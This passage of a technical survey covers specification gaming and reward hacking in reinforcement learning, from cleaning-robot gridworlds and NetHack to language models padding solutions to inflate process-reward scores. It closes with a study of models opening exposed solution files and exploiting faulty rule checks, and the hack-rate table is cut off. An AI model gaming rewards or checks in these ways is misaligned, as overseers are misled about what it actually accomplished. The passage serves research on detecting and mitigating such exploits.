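Another of Popov and colleagues' agents held the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. This was probably a learning failure, because stacking gives more reward overall. With 100 steps left, holding the brick gives a total of 25, while stacking it after ten unrewarded steps gives 90. One remedy was to drop the intermediate tests and start episodes at random points along successful attempts by an already trained agent, so that some began close to the finished stack. With only the reward for the finished stack, the agent then learned the task within a million steps in every run.

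### Tests that accept an appearance

The test for the whole task can be too broad as well. *Motif* (2023) describes an agent playing NetHack whose task was to reach a character called the Oracle. The task counts as complete when a nearby character appears to be the Oracle. The agent learned to kill a yellow mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations, and then to stay near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle. Agents trained on the task reward alone did not find this trick. This agent also had a reward for exploring sensibly, which gave it the skills to survive long enough to do so.

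Designers increasingly replace handwritten tests with neural networks that judge success from camera images. Luo, Xu and colleagues (*CriticHack*, 2026) studied one such network, Robometer, on a task much like the Lego one. A robot arm must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of a similar red nearby. In one arrangement, Robometer gave stacks of the decoy an average score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. Training on these scores raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, correct stacks scored 0.73 and training eliminated stacks of the decoy.

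Luo and colleagues predicted both results before training. They ran the initial policy, labelled each attempt, and compared the average score for the wrong outcome with the score for the outcome it would displace. This check is easy to run, but it works only if someone has already thought of the wrong outcome and that outcome occurs in the initial policy's attempts.

To fix this, the software returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting place after each attempt, then renders the images again for the network to score. A stacked decoy no longer appears stacked, and its average score falls to 0.01. After training on the new scores, the arm never stacked the decoy, and its success rate rose from 19% to 82%. A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, failed on a drawer-opening task because successful attempts also nudged the neighbouring drawers.

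### A sensor that counts visible dirt

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined an office cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess. The robot might cover a mess with something it can't see through. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small puzzle around this idea and trained an agent on it.

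The puzzle is a 5×5 grid with a bin and four units of dirt, each in its own cell. The agent can move in four directions, use its vacuum, or put a rug over the dirt in its cell. The vacuum holds one unit, which the agent has to empty into the bin before picking up another. An episode lasts 40 steps.

A sensor counts the cells, other than the bin, that show no dirt. It reads 20 at the start and can reach 24. Covering or picking up a unit of dirt raises the reading by 1, but emptying the vacuum into the bin does not change it. The true reward, 1 for each unit delivered to the bin, is a hidden performance score that the agent never receives.

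Before training anything, Osei compared two handwritten policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt, and the other took it to the bin. Their final sensor readings were almost the same, averaging 24.0 and 23.9, but the first policy delivered no dirt while the second delivered 3.6 units.

Osei then trained an agent on a single layout for 500 episodes, using a standard deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values. The agent earned reward for each increase in the sensor reading, plus a potential-based pseudo-reward. The potential depended on the distance to the nearest dirt or, when the agent was carrying dirt, on the route to the bin and then to the next unit. The trained agent reached a sensor reading of 23 but delivered no dirt to the bin.

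Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the reward it is added to, which here was the sensor reward, so the shaping theorem held. Suppose each of the four units of dirt is three moves from the next and from the bin. The agent can cover them on steps 4, 8, 12 and 16. If it delivers them instead, it picks them up on steps 4, 12, 20 and 28. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, covering is worth 2.59 and delivering 2.05. The pseudo-reward changes both values by the same amount, apart from a small remainder at the time limit, so covering is still worth more. Shaping helped the agent find dirt, but the agent earned no sensor reward for taking it to the bin.

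### A penalty equal to the gap

Osei's fix adds a penalty of 1 each time the agent covers dirt, and a penalty of 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. The training reward is the original reward minus twice this penalty. A covered unit now earns 1 − 2 = −1, while a delivered one still earns 1. In the example above, covering everything is now worth −2.59 and delivering everything is worth 2.05, as before.

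The cost has a neat property. Over an episode, let P be the total rise in the sensor reading, T the number of deliveries and C the total cost, all without discounting. Then P = T + C. To prove this, consider what can happen to one unit of dirt:

| Fate of the unit | Adds to P | Adds to T | Adds to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delivered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picked up but never delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
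| Left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the first number is the sum of the other two. Each unit has exactly one of these fates, so adding up the rows for all four units gives P = T + C. (Osei's proof omits the last row, which changes nothing.)

The proof depends on the rules of this puzzle. If the agent could carry two units, a penalty of 1 for ending the episode while carrying dirt would be too small. If it could lift a rug and put it back, it could incur the penalty twice for one unit.

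A guarantee follows if the software caps the total cost at some number K. Since T = P − C, and C is at most K,

T ≥ P − K.

If K is 1 and the sensor reading rises by 4, the agent must have delivered at least 3 units. The bound holds in every episode, not just on average. But it does not require the agent to do any work, because an agent that stands still has P = 0 and satisfies the bound with no deliveries.

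Osei has not trained an agent with such a cap, but suggests blocking actions or ending the episode once the agent has used up its allowance. Blocking actions that involve the rug is easy, but undelivered dirt is harder to limit, because it is counted only when the episode ends, and ending the episode early can leave the agent carrying a unit. The software could count each unit against the allowance at pickup and restore that amount on delivery.

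### What the repaired agent did

With the penalty, the trained agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Its final sensor reading was again 23, so the sensor alone would have shown no difference between the two agents.

Osei writes that the repaired agent had also stopped abandoning dirt, but the published totals of P = 3, T = 2 and C = 1 contradict this. Since the agent covered nothing, the 1 in C must be a unit it was still carrying at the end. The first agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent. A reading of 23 means a rise of 3, but Osei gives P as 2, which matches the agent's two uses of the rug. If the reading is right, the agent must also have been carrying a third unit at the end, and both P and C should be 3. The identity holds in either case.

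Discounting may help explain the abandoned unit. The agent earns 1 when it picks up the dirt, but the penalty of 2 comes only at the end of the episode. If the end is 14 or more steps away, the penalty counts for less than 1 at pickup, so carrying dirt until time runs out is still better than leaving it alone. An optimal agent would deliver the dirt, since that is better still and no cell is more than eight moves from the bin. But an agent that had not fully learned the route could still gain from picking dirt up and keeping it. The network's inputs also don't include the time, so the agent's choices can't depend on how near the penalty is.

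The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the repaired agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its deliveries fell back towards the first agent's level even though the penalty was still in place. The penalty probably stopped the covering, because covering no longer increased the agent's reward, while the demonstrations taught the agent to deliver. To confirm this, Osei would have to train one agent with only the penalty and another with only the demonstrations, for the same number of episodes and on more than one layout.

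### Who can see the exploit

Osei stresses that the agent never learns from the true reward, as in real tasks where that reward is unavailable. But in this puzzle, detecting the exploits takes as much information as measuring success. The identity rearranges to T = P − C, so a designer who knows the sensor total and the cost can calculate the number of deliveries, and could have rewarded those directly.

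Cheating is sometimes easier to detect than success. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for language models, a model can cheat only by editing certain files. Software can catch this by comparing the files before and after, without checking whether the model's answer is right. A real cleaning robot might similarly log each use of its rug, even if nobody could check every floor. Penalties are most useful in such cases, but the designer still has to know what cheating looks like. Osei's two penalties, for example, target exactly the two exploits built into the puzzle.

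*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that does not need such a list. It trains an agent on the faulty reward, then collects judgments about which of two attempts is better, one by this agent and one by a reference policy that may itself be mediocre. A neural network uses these judgments to learn a correction to add to the reward. If the faulty reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method tries to leave the reward unchanged. Otherwise it favors lowering the reward for the worse attempt over raising it for the better one. The agent trains again on the corrected reward, and the process repeats. In the cleaning puzzle, someone who preferred an attempt with deliveries to one with rugs would in effect supply Osei's penalty without having predicted the trick.

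One of their tests was a gridworld where the agent has to water tomatoes, but can visit a sprinkler square that makes dry tomatoes look watered. In this puzzle and three larger simulations, the repaired rewards led to better policies than the reference policy, and repairing a reward generally took fewer comparisons than learning one from scratch. However, software made the comparisons using the true reward, so the tomatoes' appearance did not affect them. Human judges can be fooled by appearances, as in an experiment Dharna and colleagues recount, where people rewarded a robot hand for grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

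### How rarely a proxy is safe against every policy

These repairs deal with one exploit at a time. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward cannot be exploited. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. Osei's sensor is hackable because covering three units scores higher than delivering two on the sensor but lower on the true reward.

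The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or does not, the two rewards are unhackable, because any gain in the proxy means at least one more clean room between the attic and bedroom, and the robot can lose at most the clean kitchen in exchange. If the proxy counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because the robot can leave the bedroom and kitchen dirty to clean the attic.

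The safe version is no longer safe once the robot can randomize its actions. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the bedroom nine times in ten scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward and nearly halves the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. If the designer allows every policy, including those that choose moves at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The result assumes finitely many states and moves, and rewards that depend only on the current state and move, but nothing about how the environment works.

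A policy's expected return is the sum, over every move in every state, of the move's reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the agent is expected to make it. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some small change in these expected counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. An agent that can freely adjust its probability of choosing each move can make that change. Ruling out poor policies does not prevent this, because the same argument applies to the policies that come close to the best proxy return.

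Potential-based shaping passes this strict test when the designer adds it to the true reward, because it shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount. The forward bonus of 2 in the row of states fails, even though walking to the goal remained the best policy. A reward can therefore be hackable without training going wrong. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that an agent would probably never encounter in training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) goes further and argues that the definition is too restrictive to identify reasonable proxies.

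The result changes if the designer allows only a finite list of policies, such as those that never choose at random. Skalse and colleagues show that there is then always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. Even then, the theorem shows only that some such proxy exists, and the designer's sensor may not be one.

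Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit either the policies available to the agent or how hard it optimises the proxy. Osei's proposed cap would do the first. Suppose policies A and B both keep the cost at or below K, and A has the higher expected sensor total. Then

T_A ≥ P_A − K > P_B − K ≥ T_B − K.

The last step holds because the sensor total is never less than the number of deliveries. Switching from B to A therefore loses fewer than K deliveries on average. If K is 1, an agent that improves its sensor total loses less than one delivery on average, and if K is 0, it loses none.

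## Language models rewarded step by step

A language model solving a mathematics problem may write hundreds of words before anyone can check its answer, so a reward for the right answer is sparse, like a reward for solving a puzzle. Researchers have tried rewarding the intermediate steps, as in puzzle environments, and have again encountered specification gaming.

### A written solution as a puzzle

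Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual setup in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word) to that text. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Researchers who reward reasoning often treat a whole step, such as a line of algebra, as one action. In a game, the model writes a move, the software carries it out, and the model sees the new position.

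Most training software sets the discount factor γ to 1, so a correct answer gets the same reward however long the solution is. As with the textbook's robot in the maze, the reward doesn't favor finishing sooner.

GRPO, a widely used training method, samples several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. If the only reward is for the final answer, every token in an attempt gets the same credit. Training then discourages correct steps in a failed attempt and encourages unnecessary steps in a successful one.

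A *process reward model* is a second neural network that scores each step of a solution, while an *outcome reward model* gives one score to the whole solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a step's score can measure either whether the step itself is correct or how likely the solution is to succeed from there. A true but useless remark can score well on both measures, since it contains no mistake and does not make the solution less likely to succeed.

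That hardly matters when the scores are used only to choose among finished solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used their process reward model to choose the best of 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. The chosen answer was correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single answer. It becomes a problem when a model trains on the scores, because the model can then change what it writes to raise them.

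### Why filler pays

Suppose the right answer earns 5 and each step earns its score, between 0 and 1. A correct solution with five steps, each scoring 0.9, earns 4.5 + 5 = 9.5. A solution with a wrong answer, five steps with the same scores, and 50 more steps that contain only the word "ready" and score 0.12 each earns 4.5 + 6 = 10.5, more than the correct solution. Adding the same filler to the correct solution would earn 15.5, and only the length limit stops the model from adding more.

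Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* when they trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with a reward for the right answer plus the sum of the step scores. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model began with steps such as "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Establish formula" (0.96), which contained no mathematics. Later steps were single words or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total came to 146.42, so the model must have written more than 140 steps.

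This is not strictly a reward cycle, because the text only gets longer and the model can never return to an earlier state. A check for cycles would therefore miss the problem. Any set of step scores can be written as differences of potentials here. Each state has only one history, so its potential can be the sum of the scores so far, and each new score is the change in that sum. The potential should be zero at the end of the episode, but the model keeps everything it has collected. Subtracting the whole sum on the last step, as Forbes and colleagues did with novelty bonuses, would correct this but could teach an inexperienced model not to finish.

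Filler also appears outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write critiques and was rewarded when they resembled human ones. The first reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, and the model wrote far too many critiques. A later version also accounted for irrelevant critiques. After longer training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

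### Capped and differenced scores

Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. The first, *Clip*, sets a threshold η and replaces a step's score p with

min(p − η, 0).

A step that scores above the threshold η gets a reward of 0, and a step that scores below it gets a negative reward equal to the shortfall. With η at 0.8, a step scoring 0.95 gets 0 and a filler step scoring 0.12 gets −0.68, so adding filler can no longer increase the total reward.

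The second repair, *Delta*, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score. The last step earns no process reward, because the reward for the answer already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, because the later scores cancel. This happens in a solution of any length, so 140 extra steps leave the total unchanged.

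Delta is not potential-based shaping in the sense of the original theorem, although it subtracts neighbouring scores. Its step rewards add up to the score of the first step, which the model chooses, whereas true shaping would add the same amount to every solution. Gao and colleagues weight step scores by 1 and the right answer by 5, so an opening that scores 0.5 higher can make up for a ten-percentage-point lower chance of being right. This distortion is limited, and a correct solution still always earns more than an incorrect one.

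The table shows the percentage of MATH test problems that the small model solved when it always chose the most likely next token.

| Training reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9 |
| Right answer only | 30.6 |
| Right answer plus step scores | 11.2 |
| Right answer plus Clip | 30.3 |
| Right answer plus Delta | 30.7 |
| Right answer plus both | 31.4 |

The figure for plain step scores comes from the first of five passes through the training problems because the model got much worse after that. The two repairs removed nearly all the harm, but the model scored less than a point higher than when it was rewarded only for right answers. Across six models, training with both repairs gave better results than rewarding only right answers on almost every measure.

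Gao and colleagues also examined two simpler remedies, subtracting a fixed penalty for each step and dividing the total reward by the solution's length. They constructed solutions with repeated steps or sentences and found that, under either remedy, these could still score higher than a correct solution. With a penalty of 0.1, for instance, a filler step that scores 0.12 still adds 0.02 to the total.

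### Valuing a solution by its weakest step

Cheng and colleagues attribute the problem to summing the step scores. When people use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they usually judge each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can invalidate the argument. Training on the sum therefore optimizes a different quantity from the one that worked well for choosing solutions.

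In one example, the model had to rotate a complex number about a point. It spent three steps planning and six solving, and got the answer wrong. The process reward model gives negative scores to steps it judges incorrect. Under summation, each step's credit is its own score plus all later scores. Under the *weakest-step* rule, every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as credit, and later steps get zero.

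| Step | Score | Credit from adding | Credit from the weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Adding the scores encourages all three planning steps and discourages every attempt to solve the problem. The model would have scored higher by stopping after the plan (2.71 instead of 2.54). Cheng and colleagues observed this behaviour in training and call it "only thinking, not solving". In practice they soften the weakest-step rule by weighting low scores heavily instead of counting only the lowest. In this example, the softened rule puts the largest penalty on step 5, where the first mistake occurs.

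The weakest-step rule made training far more stable. When step scores were added together, training collapsed by training step 25, and by step 80 the average score of the model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. With the weakest-step rule and no access to correct answers, the model reached 49.3%. A model rewarded only for right answers reached 48.3% and needed about three times as many training steps to match the weakest-step model's accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

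The best average, 53.3%, came from using the weakest-step rule throughout and also rewarding right answers on a tenth of the problems. This overstates the combination's advantage, since most of the gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three methods averaged between 45% and 46%. But the combination also had the best average with the two other models that Cheng and colleagues trained, by two to three points.

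### When saying less is safer

The weakest-step rule removes the incentive to add filler, but it creates an incentive to write too little. Another step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a model with no reward for the right answer scores best by writing something short and harmless. Around training step 270, the models trained on step scores alone began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which reads from left to right and scores "Thank you" without information about whether a solution follows. They saw this behavior in every run that used step scores alone, and it stopped when they added the right-answer reward on a tenth of the problems. The averages above come from the best saved version of each model, so they do not reflect the later decline.

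Clip has the same property, as does a formula in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The formula rewards each step with the logarithm of its probability of being correct, so a step with probability 0.95 gets a reward of −0.05 and one with probability 0.2 gets −1.61. An empty solution gets 0, the highest possible process reward, so the model's only incentive to write anything is the reward for a right answer.

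*Cliff* (2026) gives credit only for the part of a solution before its first mistake. A long wrong solution could still earn more than a short correct one, so its designers calculated how much weight the valid part of a wrong solution could safely have. In their data, correct solutions were about 30% as long as the longest ones. A correct solution therefore always scores higher if each word in the valid part of a wrong one earns less than 0.3 times as much as a word in a correct one. The weight must be much smaller to rule out any gain from padding, and they set it to zero in their main experiments. They add that a longer valid part is not always padding, because the model may have got further before going wrong. The judge again has to tell the two apart.

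### Learning the distance from other attempts

In a game with definite positions, software can work out which moves made progress without a judge. Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RewardFlow*, do this by pooling several attempts at the same task:

1. The language model makes a group of attempts, for example at one Sokoban level.
2. The software merges identical positions from different attempts into one point of a graph and draws an arrow for every move that any attempt made.
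3. Starting from the solved positions, it works backwards along the arrows to find the shortest known route d from each position to a solution.
4. It gives each position a potential of 0.9ᵈ, or zero if no known route leads to a solution.
5. Each move earns the potential of the new position minus that of the old one.

In a small example from the paper, one attempt goes from A to C and then fails, while another goes from A to B to C and then succeeds. C is one move from the solution, so its potential is 0.9. A and B can both reach C in one move, so theirs is 0.81. The table compares the resulting rewards with those of GiGPO, an earlier method that credits each move with the discounted outcome of its own attempt.

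| Move | Attempt | RewardFlow | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | failed | 0.09 | 0 |
| C to failure | failed | −0.90 | 0 |
| A to B | solved | 0 | 0.81 |
| B to C | solved | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| C to solution | solved | 0.10 | 1 |

GiGPO favours the detour through B because the attempt that took it happened to succeed, whereas RewardFlow favours going straight to C, although no attempt has yet made that move and then solved the task.

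This is close to the Sokoban shaping of Yang, Preuss and Plaat, who used a search program to compute the distance to the solution. RewardFlow needs no solver, and building the graph and computing the rewards takes only one or two seconds per training step. But if every attempt in the group fails, every potential is zero and the moves get no reward.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. ALFWorld contains household tasks described in text, and WebShop contains shopping tasks on web pages. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

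| Task | Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GiGPO | RewardFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 3 | 18.0 | 22.9 | 19.8 | 49.5 |
| Sokoban | 7 | 25.0 | 26.0 | 37.8 | 67.4 |
| ALFWorld | 3 | 13.5 | 49.2 | 64.6 | 75.5 |
| ALFWorld | 7 | 16.4 | 70.6 | 80.7 | 84.6 |
| WebShop | 3 | 0.5 | 49.0 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| WebShop | 7 | 0.3 | 65.1 | 70.6 | 74.7 |

The gain is largest in Sokoban, where GRPO barely improved the models. The boards were only 6×6, and identical boards are easy to recognise. A push that traps a box also immediately causes a drop to zero, if another attempt had solved the level from the position before the push. When Feng and colleagues averaged over the routes leading out of each position instead of using the shortest one, the smaller model's success rate fell from 49.5% to 33.6%.

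In question answering with a search engine, no two pages of results are exactly alike, so the software merges pages with similar meanings. On this task, the gain over GiGPO was only about two percentage points.

Part of RewardFlow's improvement comes from cleaning the data. In a separate ALFWorld test, GiGPO rose from 75.2% to 78.6% when it used RewardFlow's method of recognising positions and discarding invalid moves. RewardFlow reached 82.8%, so its rewards account for roughly four points of the 7.6-point difference.

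### Does RewardFlow keep the guarantee?

The rewards in the table above are differences between potentials, with no discount factor, which is correct when γ is 1. The 0.9 only sets how fast the potential falls with distance. Over an attempt, the rewards add up to the final potential minus the first. Feng and colleagues use this to prove that a successful attempt always earns more in total than a failed one from the same start, even if the graph is missing some routes.

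This result is weaker than the shaping theorem because the final potential is not always zero. An attempt that runs out of time one move from the solution keeps 0.9. Suppose a solution earns a reward of 1 on top of its final potential of 1, and a dead end earns 0. Before subtracting the starting potential, a policy that solves the task 40% of the time and otherwise reaches a dead end averages 0.8, while one that always stops a move short earns 0.9 without ever solving it. In Sokoban the second policy could earn more by making the last move, so this is mainly a concern for tasks where that move may fail.

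A bigger departure is that the software rescales these rewards before training on them. For each position, it subtracts the average reward of the moves made there and divides by the spread of those rewards. In the example, the rewards of 0.09 and 0 at A become 1 and −1, and so do the rewards of 0.10 and −0.90 at C. A detour of one move now counts as heavily as ruining the attempt, and the values no longer cancel along a route. Feng and colleagues say that their result applies only before this adjustment.

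When each move's reward is compared with the average for its position, even a loop can have a positive total. Suppose that in one position the model has tried a winning move, a step back and a fatal push, once each, with rewards of 0.10, −0.09 and −0.90. The average is about −0.30, so the step back counts as good. If stepping forward again is the better of two moves tried in the previous position, it counts as good too, and the loop's total is positive.

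The model still can't gain reward by circling as the simulated bicycle did. RewardFlow never adds up the adjusted values of later moves, so a move gets no credit for leading to a state where more reward is available. Once the model stops making the fatal push, the average rises to almost zero, so the step back counts as bad.

The method therefore relies on roughly correct distances, whereas the shaping theorem holds for any potential. Choosing the move with the highest reward would always be correct if the graph contained every shortest route, but when it doesn't, a good move can be heavily penalized. Suppose a position is five moves from the solution by the best known route, so its potential is 0.59. One of its moves leads to a new position that is actually two moves from the solution, but no attempt has succeeded from there. That move earns −0.59, the same as a fatal mistake.

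The reward for the final result helps correct such errors, and it proved essential. Trained with both kinds of reward, the middle-sized model solved 75.5% of ALFWorld tasks. It solved 59.4% with final-result rewards alone and 7.0% with move rewards alone, which is below the 13.5% it solved before training.

### A theorem for episodes of limited length

Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, state the shaping theorem for this setting, with no discounting and a fixed maximum number of steps. They train a small controller that directs a language model without changing it. At each step, the controller chooses whether the model should look something up, use a tool, write a draft, check it, revise it or submit it.

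Let G be the final score of an attempt and H the number of steps. The designer may choose a different potential function Φₜ for each step t, as long as the potentials are bounded and Φ_H is zero. The pseudo-reward at step t is

Φₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ).

The potentials cancel as in the original theorem, leaving a total reward of G − Φ₀(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Letting the potential depend on the step number is useful because a finished draft may be worth more early on than just before the deadline.

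Yi and Song also prove that a bonus for a pattern of action, such as checking one's work, can change the best policy. In their one-step example, submitting earns 1 and checking earns 0, so submitting is best. Adding a bonus greater than 1 for checking makes checking best.

Designers can easily avoid setting a single bonus larger than the task reward, but smaller bonuses can add up to more than that reward when the controller can check many times. At 0.05 per check, 39 checks before submitting would earn 1.95, nearly twice the reward for a perfect result.

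Yi and Song set all the potentials to zero, though they could have used them safely, and rewarded only the final score. The controller still learned to check before submitting. Across six kinds of task, the number of attempts with such a check rose from 1 to 113 out of 1,080. Accuracy rose by 10 points on coding but changed little on the other five kinds, falling slightly on three of them. On two separate tasks adapted from public benchmarks, it rose by 18.2 and 13.2 points.

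They also tried a controller that always had to check before submitting. Its accuracy stayed within about half a point of the original on seven of the eight tasks and fell by 2.3 points on the other. A bonus for checking would therefore have paid for something that, by itself, did almost nothing for the result. (The coding result is less clear-cut evidence for rewarding only results, because the final score there includes some credit for testing and checking.)

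### Step rewards or final results?

Liu and colleagues find that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage in training is much less clear, and rewards for the final result sometimes work better. Feng and colleagues tested several ready-made process reward models on ALFWorld with their smallest language model. With the best of them, the success rate was 48.4%, compared with 50.0% for GRPO without a process reward model and 62.8% for RewardFlow.

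These results are evidence against learned judges of steps more than against step rewards in general. RewardFlow also rewards every move, but it bases the rewards on what happened in the task and recomputes them from each new group of attempts. If a judge's scores stay fixed, the model has time to learn what the judge overrates. RewardFlow works best where software can recognise when two attempts have reached the same position, which is easy in Sokoban but hard in a written proof.

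A model rewarded only for the final result learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong. It can also exploit that reward. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in their combined method, training collapsed within five steps after long, repetitive answers began to pass the answer checker. They tried giving such answers no reward, but the model found forms of repetition that their detector missed. Yang and colleagues argue in their survey that a sparse reward is still harder to exploit, because each added reward gives the model another thing to exploit.

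The remaining option is to use step rewards early and then remove them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tried this with agents that edit videos. When the step reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after the 30th training update while the reward for the finished video fell. The agents used up their allowed steps, and 44.1% of attempts ended without a result, compared with 0.3% when only the result was rewarded.

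The researchers then reduced the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three of the four kinds of task, the agents scored 0.568 on average, about the same as the 0.559 with the final reward alone. On the fourth, making fine cuts, they improved on the untrained model by 0.141 instead of 0.050. Fading out a novelty bonus had failed on Montezuma's Revenge, where agents seldom earned any task reward without the bonus. The video agents were already delivering results, so they could still learn from the final reward after the step reward was gone.

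## Sliding tiles and Tower of Hanoi with planted loopholes

Rewarding only the final result does not prevent gaming, because an agent may reach that result in a way the designer did not intend. In a puzzle, it might find the answer in a file or discover that the software accepts an illegal move. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models do this. They planted both kinds of loophole in text versions of familiar puzzles and had software record every use.

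Researchers had mostly looked for specification gaming after a run, by reading transcripts or having another language model judge them. Reading transcripts is slow and a judge can be wrong, although *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found a language-model judge highly effective in clear-cut programming cases. With a planted loophole, the software only has to check whether the agent opened a particular file or made a particular kind of move.

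### An exposed answer and a faulty rule

The puzzles come from TextArena, a collection of text games. The model plays by calling tools, such as one that moves a tile, and can also list, open and edit files in a small simulated file system. Every action passes through a software wrapper, which checks whether the action uses a planted loophole.

One loophole is a file that exposes the solution. In Wordle, where the player has to guess a five-letter word, the file contains the secret word. In the sliding puzzle, it lists the moves that solve the board. The wrapper records a hack when the model opens the file.

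The other loophole is a faulty rule check in the game's code, which the model can read. In the 4×4 sliding puzzle, the faulty code lets the player swap any two adjacent tiles. In the 3×3 puzzle, solving the position 2 1 3 / 5 4 6 / 7 8 _ takes at least eight legal moves. With the same fault, it would take two swaps.

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The faulty code allows larger disks on smaller ones. With n disks, a legal solution takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With the fault, the player can move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, reversing their order, then move the largest to its destination and the others on top of it, restoring their order. This takes 2n − 1 moves, so seven disks need 13 moves instead of 127.

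No choice of pseudo-reward would close these loopholes. The game rewards a solved board, which is what the designer wants, and the shortcut lies in the environment. Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to the return of a fair solution and a copied one, so the shortcut stays just as attractive. Milestone rewards don't help, because copied moves pass the same milestones. A check for high reward with low success would miss the shortcut, since the agent does solve the puzzle. A designer who knew about the file could penalise opening it, but deleting it would be simpler.

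Roth and colleagues did not train the models on these puzzles. They gave each model a prompt and observed what it did.

### What the two rates measure

A *game* is one attempt at a puzzle. A *trajectory* is one or more games in a row, with the earlier games kept in the model's memory. The *hack rate* is the share of trajectories in which the model uses a planted loophole at least once. With three games per trajectory, a hack rate of 30% means that the model used a loophole in between 10% and 30% of its games.

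The *hack-free win rate* is the share of games a model wins, counting only games in which it uses no loophole. It is meant to measure skill, but it can overstate the skill of a model that uses loopholes only when stuck. If a model wins five easy games fairly and uses a loophole in five hard ones, its hack-free win rate is 100%.

### How often twelve models used the loopholes

For their main comparison, Roth and colleagues ran each of twelve models on every puzzle for five trajectories of three games each. Eleven puzzles had an exposed solution (about 55 trajectories per model), and five had a faulty rule (about 25). The table gives the hack rates in percent.

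| Model | Exposed solution | Faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.6 | 40 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12 | 50 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8 | 40 |
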